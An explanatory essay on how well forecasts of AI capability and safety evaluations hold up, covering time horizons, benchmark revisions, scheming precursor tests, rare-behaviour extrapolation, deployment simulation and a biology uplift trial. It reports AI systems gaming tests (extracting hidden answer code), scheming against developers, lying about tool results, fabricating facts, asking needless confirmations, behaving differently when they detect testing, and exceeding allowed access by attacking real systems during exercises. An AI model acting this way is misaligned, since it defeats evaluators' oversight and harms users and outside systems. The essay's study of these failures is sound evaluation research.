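A forecast can therefore be right about the best released model and too low for the best model in existence. Steady progress is also easy to mistake for a recent acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting a doubling of the rate gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. METR based its estimate on much closer access to one company, but a rate fitted to a single year could later fall and may not hold for other developers.

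### Time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half of the time, METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task and h is the horizon. The probability is one half when t equals h, and it falls as tasks get longer. The original study combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide enough range, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The shortest tasks were software steps of one to 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems that experts had eight hours to work on.

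Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster needs only a starting value and a doubling time:

later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time in days)

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, its horizon would have been 60 × 2^(346/207) minutes, or about 3.2 hours. At the faster rate METR estimated from models released since 2024, one doubling every 89 days, it would have been nearly 15 hours. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes.

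The faster rate was not available in February 2025, though its forecast looks far better. METR (2026) fitted it to models from most of the intervening year and published it in January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 appeared. A fairer test starts in January 2026 from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes and was 73 days older than Opus 4.6. The table also includes a forecast made through the capability index, using Ho and colleagues' published formula for converting capability into a time horizon.

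| Starting point | Assumed growth | Forecast for Opus 4.6 (minutes) | Measured value divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling in 207 days | 191 | 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling in 89 days | 888 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None (persistence) | 320 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling in 207 days | 409 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Doubling in 89 days | 565 | 1.3 |
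| GPT-5, through the index | 0.55 units a year | 498 | 1.4 |

The measured value is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The one-year forecast at the old rate, just over three hours, falls below this range. All four forecasts that start from later models fall inside it, though the one that assumes no growth only just does. The Opus 4.6 result is therefore good evidence that progress in 2025 was faster than the long-run rate, but it can't show which of the January forecasts was best.

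The starting points also add error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are single models that may lie above or below the trend line, and any gap shifts the forecast by the same percentage. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 20% below the line, a forecast starting from the line would have been about 240 minutes instead of 190.

The choice of fitting period matters even more for longer forecasts. METR's January data gave a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a full year, these imply growth of about 7 times and 17 times, respectively. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the same update, settled on about 10 times a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster choosing between these rates has to judge whether the faster growth since 2024 will last, which can't be determined from the fitted line.

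#### When the ruler runs out

METR also changed its suite during the forecast period, adding longer tasks in version 1.1 and removing some flawed ones. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes when METR first measured it, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong. METR's table of January 2026 gave it 214 minutes, 56% more. In March, METR corrected an error in its analysis and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Scoring a forecast made on the old scale against results on the new one would treat both revisions as changes in the models' abilities.

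The larger problem is a shortage of hard tasks. The curve gives a good estimate of a model's horizon only if the model fails a fair number of tasks longer than that horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or more, so one success or failure among them can move the estimate by hours. METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated in a February progress report.

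METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends heavily on how cheating is scored. Metavert gives about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

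If we start again from Opus 4.5, the old doubling time of 207 days predicts a time horizon of 11.4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol at its release in July 2026, and the newer one of 89 days predicts 31 hours. If cheating counts as failure, the old forecast was almost exactly right and the new one was nearly three times too high. If the cheating runs are discarded, both forecasts were too low, but the new one was much closer. Because the more accurate forecast depends on how cheating is treated, anyone scoring such a forecast would have to fix that rule before seeing the runs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

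A correct horizon forecast may also have limited practical use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ from real work, for example in being scored automatically and involving no other people or agents. The objection matters little for forecasting the next model's horizon, which will be measured on the same kind of task, but it matters much more for predicting what the model will do in a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

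### Dated forecasts for particular benchmarks

Pimpale and colleagues forecast how agents would score in January 2026 by predicting Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. They predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the best systems and 54% for models with a simple, uniform set of tools. The gap reflects *elicitation*, the use of prompts, tools and extra computation to improve a model's performance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple setup, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%.

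The best company-reported score in December 2025 was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5 (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). The high-elicitation forecast was therefore about 6 points too high, while assuming no change from 62.2% would have been almost 19 points too low. This makes the forecast useful for a period of nearly a year. The overestimate was unexpected because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might forecast too low, as it ignored gains from letting models compute for longer. The 54% forecast can only be tested with a result from the same simple tools, not with the companies' scores.

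*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, was too optimistic on the same benchmark. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the scenario required 85% by the end of the month, when the best score was 75%. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, so assuming no progress would have given an error of 11 points, hardly larger than the scenario's 10. But in early 2026, the index trend and the faster horizon trend were both somewhat too low.

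Expert forecasts have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that models would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but models reached 33%. The forecast and the result refer to different sets of problems, so a difference in difficulty may explain some of the 19-point gap.

### Flawed and revised benchmarks

Faulty questions limit the score a model can achieve, as Ho and colleagues point out, so a forecast can be too high for any model to reach. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem properly might score only around 84%, less than the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast. The audit also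 found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which pushes scores up. The 6-point error could therefore be smaller or larger on a version of the test without either flaw.

Correcting a benchmark makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Epoch replaced its FrontierMath problems with a second version in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of them. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version. An older model's published score may come from the original version, in which case the difference between the two scores reflects both progress in AI and corrections to the test. To separate these effects, an evaluator has to run at least a few old models on the new version.

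Composite scores can change even faster. The company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks, and it revised the index twice within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the results for the two leading models:

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
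| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

Neither model changed, but the first revision removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated, and the second added new tests of agents. A forecast that the next leading model would score 60 could have been right under the first version and wrong under the third. A forecast of which model would lead could have been right under an earlier version, only for a later one to show a tie.

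Evaluators must also decide what to do when a model doesn't answer. Fable 5 refused some prompts, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when evaluators counted the substitute answers, and dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures. A leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, left out nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had used a fallback model. Fable 5.2's score therefore covers 113 tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra's covers all 122, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the nine tasks were unusually hard, the comparison favours Fable 5.2.

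An index like Epoch's works better when tests are retired, because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and can link old models to new ones through the tests they share. These links are weaker when few models have taken both the old and the new tests. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model has yet done well. As later models score higher on these benchmarks, the estimates for earlier models can change too. Scoring an index forecast fairly therefore requires a saved copy of the index values and benchmark list from the day of the forecast.

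## Safety tests: small early tests against later, direct or larger ones

AI companies' safety policies often rely on precursor tests, which measure a skill that a model would need for some dangerous behaviour. If models gain the skill before they show the behaviour, a high precursor score gives developers an early warning. The pooled result is a model's average score on the precursor tests, and the target is its score on a direct test of the behaviour.

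### An early warning for scheming

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks such a warning for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. In May 2024 Apollo built precursor tests of two skills. Self-reasoning tests require a model to understand its own situation, for example by noticing that a filter is blocking a word it needs for an email. Theory-of-mind tests require it to track what someone else knows, for example by ordering party supplies without revealing a baby's sex to the parent.

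In December 2024 Apollo Research published direct tests of in-context scheming. In each test, a model receives a goal and can discover that its developers or users want something else, to see whether it deceives or subverts them. Every test in both sets had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints in the harder versions. For the comparison, the team ran each of 22 models 100 times on each test and used the success rates as scores.

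General capability scores correlated at 0.816 with the precursor scores but at only 0.412 with the scheming scores, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. Squared, these correlations mean that general capability accounts for about 67% of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores. If general capability were the only link between the two sets, precursor scores would account for about 11% of the variation in scheming scores (0.816² × 0.412²), and a general benchmark index would be the better predictor. Chan suggests judging forecasters against people who know only basic facts about a model, such as its size and training compute. Precursor tests should have a similar baseline.

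Apollo Research tested the warning in three ways:

- **Thresholds.** The team looked for pairs of scores that would support a claim such as "no model below 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on scheming". They tried 100 pairs at each difficulty. Some had few misses, but often for almost trivial reasons, as when the scheming threshold was 0.85. Many pairs with a precursor threshold at least as high as the scheming threshold missed models that schemed.
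- **Ordering.** For the warning to come first, models should score higher on precursor tests than on scheming tests of the same difficulty. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones.
- **Linear prediction.** Precursor scores predicted scheming scores with low R² values. The easy versions did best, but nobody could have known that in advance, so a real forecast would have been worse.

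The hard precursor tests were misleading because success often depended on a single unexpected insight. In the filter task, the model had to suspect that something was changing its output, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Even very capable models often didn't check and scored zero, which a developer could easily have mistaken for evidence that scheming was still far off.

Apollo Research calls the work a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few tests. The scheming tests also mix capability (whether a model can scheme) with propensity (whether it does), and propensity can change without much change in skill. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, also by Apollo Research, reports significantly lower scheming rates in the released version of Claude Opus 4 than in an earlier checkpoint, a drop that tests of component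 skills could not have been expected to predict.

Some researchers question whether such targets measure scheming. Harry Mayne of Oxford University argues in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that a model is scheming only if it acts of its own volition, whereas even the hard versions of Apollo Research's tests instruct the model to achieve its goal at all costs. Noise in the targets would weaken the correlation even if the precursor tests were good.

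Precursors have worked better for a narrower target. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a language model in training will develop induction heads, internal circuits that continue patterns from earlier in a text. The forecasts are based on an earlier change in the circuitry, not a test score. They had calibrated intervals and passed a blind, preregistered test, and the method gave no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had blocked the capability. Forecasting one well-understood circuit is much easier than forecasting scheming, for which nobody has identified an equivalent sequence of steps.

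There is no agreed standard for how well a substitute test should predict. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests requiring an R² above 0.25 on new, similar tasks before applying the results to less similar ones. An R² of 0.25 reduces the typical error by only 13% compared with always guessing the average, so a test could meet this standard and still be unreliable as a warning. Apollo Research recommends testing the dangerous capability directly whenever possible.

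### What a clean record allows

A direct test can also miss a behaviour if it is too small. Suppose every use of a model has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures allowed in a million uses |
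|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | 153,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model with no failures in 1,000 tests could therefore still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't establish that. By the same calculation, the 18 runs without a false alarm are consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, and a model that fails all 100 runs of a hard precursor test may still pass it 3% of the time.

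Real tests often give weaker assurance than the formula suggests. If the 1,000 tests consist of 100 prompts with ten runs each, and the result depends entirely on the prompt, they count as only 100 tests and the bound is 3%. If a grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles. Pooling can help, since 1,000 clean tests on each of five earlier models would lower the bound to 0.06%. But that bound applies to the next model only if that model fails at the same rate as the earlier ones.

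### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Evaluators can measure how likely each query is to cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's reply to a given query will show the behaviour being tested. A query that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

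The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score and assumes a straight-line relationship among the highest scores:

ψ = −log(−log p)

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximum values, shows that many distributions approach this pattern far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in a small sample, then extend the line to predict the highest score in a larger one.

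For example, suppose the highest probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The highest probability is then forecast to be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000, although no query in the original sample had a probability above 0.01%.

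To test the method, the team generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the small sample, so it extrapolated from typical queries as well as extreme ones. The table shows the mean error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

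| Queries in the sample | Queries to predict | Extreme-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

Across all settings, the mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude for the extreme-tail method and 2.4 for the baseline. The extreme-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% when the team used 900 queries to predict 90,000. If the 1.7 average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method gives no uncertainty range that would help a developer identify these forecasts.

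For safety, underestimates are more serious than overestimates. The extreme-tail method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its advantage was larger when the team predicted how often queries would cross a danger threshold that no query in the sample had crossed. Its mean error there was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline.

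A smaller experiment sampled many full replies to each query and checked them for useful instructions, which is closer to real misuse. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half of the time. In another experiment, the team used forecasts to choose which of two models should generate attack queries. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often.

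All of these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The large set was also at most 1,000 times the size of the small one. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude, twice as many as in any of these tests, and the effect of an error in the slope grows with that distance. Jones and colleagues nonetheless think that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation.

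A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reports that results on 30% of a set of harmful queries reliably forecast results on the other 70%. This is a much easier test, because the larger group is only about twice the size of the smaller. The set also consists of 309 original queries with 25 paraphrases each, so a random split puts versions of almost every original in both groups. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small sample of tasks better forecasts their worst failures.

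### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecasts with the behaviour of released models. Evaluators take recent conversations between users and the current model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write another. Automated graders measure the share of bad replies, which is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders measure the share in real conversations.

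*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, from about 1.3 million conversations. The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes.

The median error was a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between forecast and actual rates on a log scale was 0.91. Persistence, which means repeating the previous model's rates, does nearly as well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both the simulation and persistence, and correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 respectively. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will have a high correlation. The preregistered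 comparison also found no evidence that the simulation was better than persistence (p = 0.66).

The similar averages conceal large differences for individual behaviours. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
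| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common as the simulation had forecast. To find out why, the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations and still got the wrong rate, which showed that the simulated environment differed from the real one. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

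Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation beat persistence for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation because it includes only behaviours for which persistence was wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before release which behaviours those will be.

The simulation looks more useful when compared with OpenAI's existing safety tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in rates of prohibited content, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 and the existing tests predicted 7. Of all 27 changes, the simulation predicted 20 and the existing tests predicted 16. The simulation also forecast the rates themselves better (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes and does not consider this result confirmatory.

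Even a very large simulation has trouble with rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues assumed that an audit would need at least ten examples of a new kind of misbehaviour to reveal a pattern. With about 700,000 conversations and an allowance for up to ten new kinds, they could therefore rule out only rates above 2.9 per 100,000, whereas the simple zero-failure bound for the same sample is 0.4 per 100,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about direct testing in general, because the most severe behaviours are often among the rarest.

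Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of cases, the public data still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, which is a little better than chance.

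### When a model recognises a test

To see how easily a model can recognise a test, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It recognised most of the traditional tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

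A model's ability to recognise tests affects a forecast only if it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it classifies an interaction as a test and 1% of the time otherwise. If it classifies 99% of tests and 5% of real uses as tests, its failure rate is about 0.11% in testing and 0.96% in use. Running a million more tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.11%. Tests and real uses are not exchangeable in this case, because an evaluator who knows about the difference would expect more failures in use.

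There is experimental evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, while adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it. In open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant, and that a model's ability to detect tests often did little to predict whether its behaviour would change. A high detection rate is therefore a reason to check for a difference in behaviour, but it does not show how large that difference is.

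Whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines the forecast also depends on what causes it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the task from clues in the surrounding environment. If real users also set tasks that look like tests, the model will be just as suspicious in use, and the forecast can still hold. But a fake file system that no real user has would make the tests unrepresentative. The institute compares its tests with records of its own staff's coding sessions to tell the two causes apart.

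A model's mistaken belief about whether it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In a 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and none had included an exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

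Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, mainly because the models were rarely in such a situation. When the company recreated that situation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Pooled results from millions of ordinary transcripts would have predicted those rates very poorly.

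In the recreated tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems. During the real attack, Mythos 5 had also repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Making that evidence clearer in reruns didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. In the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiments, thinking about a test made models behave better, whereas Mythos 5 attacked real systems while claiming to be in a test. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that it always makes a model look safer.

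## Biology: benchmarks and pilots against a larger laboratory trial

Safety tests like those above score a model working alone, but the risk of biological misuse also depends on what people can do with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half with language models and the rest with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the main tasks. Benchmarks, a small pilot and a panel of forecasters had all suggested a benefit, so the trial is a good test of how well such evidence predicts the results of a larger human study.

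### Evidence before the trial

The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of 322 questions about why experiments fail and how to fix them. About three dozen leading experts who answered parts of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR by a researcher who helped run the trial. But no novices took part in these comparisons. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a wrong answer.

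Some earlier studies did involve people, but mostly tested planning. Hong and colleagues cite studies by RAND, OpenAI and others in which participants used a model to find information or write a protocol. Anthropic also ran longer trials of how much Claude helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It also reports that some earlier uplift studies had only eight to ten participants.

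Hands-on evidence was even scarcer. Hong and colleagues list laboratory studies by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory, and describe such work as rare and either short or very small (ten people or fewer). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives full results for the Los Alamos pilot. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a procedure that takes about three days. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. The risk ratios below come from the individual results.

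| Outcome | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Risk ratio (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 (0.5 to 20) |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| Finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 (0.4 to 5.4) |

A forecaster could have used this pilot to predict that AI would triple the success rate or raise it by a third, depending on which outcome they chose. All three intervals are consistent with no benefit. An expert helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy without AI to reveal much uplift. They presented the pilot as a way to learn how to run such studies, not as an estimate of the effect.

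Hong and colleagues cite the planning studies and pilots without combining their results. A meta-analysis would have been difficult because there is no obvious common scale for scoring written plans and finished experiments. People who wanted to predict the trial's result had to use their own judgement to combine this evidence.

### The trial's results

The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the models and 76 to use only the internet. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the usual biological safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know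 which group each sample came from.

The trial had five tasks. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing the three core tasks, which together model the essential steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

| Task | Internet only | With language models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
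| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The main result depends on only nine people who completed the core tasks, four with access to language models and five without. If one more person had completed them with a model and one fewer without, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. With two more and two fewer, it would have been almost 2. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also warns that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

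The outcome also depends on whether the same people succeed at every core task. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without, but slightly fewer people with models assembled the DNA (12 compared with 14). Only four people with models and five without completed every core task. A model could therefore help with one difficult task without increasing the number of people who finish them all.

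#### How much uplift is still possible

With so few completions, the trial had little power to detect moderate effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If models really raised the completion rate by 42%, from 6.6% to about 9.4%, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to detect that difference with 80% probability.

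The confidence intervals rule out a large percentage-point increase in completion rates more clearly than a large relative increase. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points lower with models to 6.9 points higher, which excludes a gain of 15 points, but the interval for the risk ratio includes a doubling. These results are compatible because the true completion rate without AI may be very low. For example, a rise from 3% to 7.5% is a gain of only 4.5 points but a ratio of 2.5.

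To get a more sensitive estimate, Hong and colleagues fitted one Bayesian model to all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. The risk ratio for the core tasks was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model's assumptions) from 0.69 to 2.35. For a new task of a similar kind, the ratio was 1.42, and its interval, in effect a prediction interval, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval for the main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.

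The estimate for a new task implies an 85.5% chance of some benefit. If the distribution is roughly normal on the log scale, there is about a 13% chance that models at least double the success rate and a 1% chance that they triple it. The trial is therefore strong evidence against very large effects of these models on such tasks and weaker evidence against a doubling, but it doesn't rule out an improvement of a third or a half.

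This estimate has its own weaknesses. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, and five tasks provide little evidence for predicting a sixth. The estimate is also for a typical single task, so it doesn't predict whether someone will complete a whole sequence. A person can be helped through several stages and still fail at the last.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a small early lead tends to carry over.

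### What the planners and forecasters expected

The trial's designers had to predict success rates for each core task to decide how many people to recruit. Those predictions are the nearest thing to a pooled forecast from the earlier expert advice and pilot testing. Hong and colleagues attribute the shortage of completions to tasks that proved much harder than the advice and testing had suggested.

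| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The errors differed by task. For growing cells, the designers predicted the internet group's success rate almost exactly but underestimated how much models would help. (The paper's discussion says success without models was much higher than anticipated, which doesn't fit the assumed 53%.) For producing the virus, they greatly overestimated both success rates, but the ratio they predicted between the two, 1.5, was very close to the observed 1.54. The clearest failure was DNA assembly, where they expected models to raise the success rate by 27 percentage points, but the observed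 rate was about 3 points lower with models.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 77 people to predict the main outcome before the results were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the panel of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts. The gain and the errors are calculated from those medians, in percentage points.

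| Forecasters | Internet only | With models | Implied gain | Error in internet-only rate | Error in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 5.4 | 16.4 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 1.4 | 9.4 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 23.4 | 11.4 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | – | – |

The whole panel's median forecast for the group with models was 21.8 points too high. Overestimating how well novices would do with only the internet accounted for 5.4 points of this error, and overestimating the gain from AI accounted for the other 16.4. Among the virologists, by contrast, about two thirds of the error came from misjudging how well novices would do without AI.

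Chance could explain the panel's smaller error but not the larger one. If 12% of novices could complete the core tasks without AI, there would be about a 9% chance of five or fewer completions among 76 people. If 27% could complete them with models, the chance of four or fewer among 77 would be around one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that chance would be only about 0.4%.

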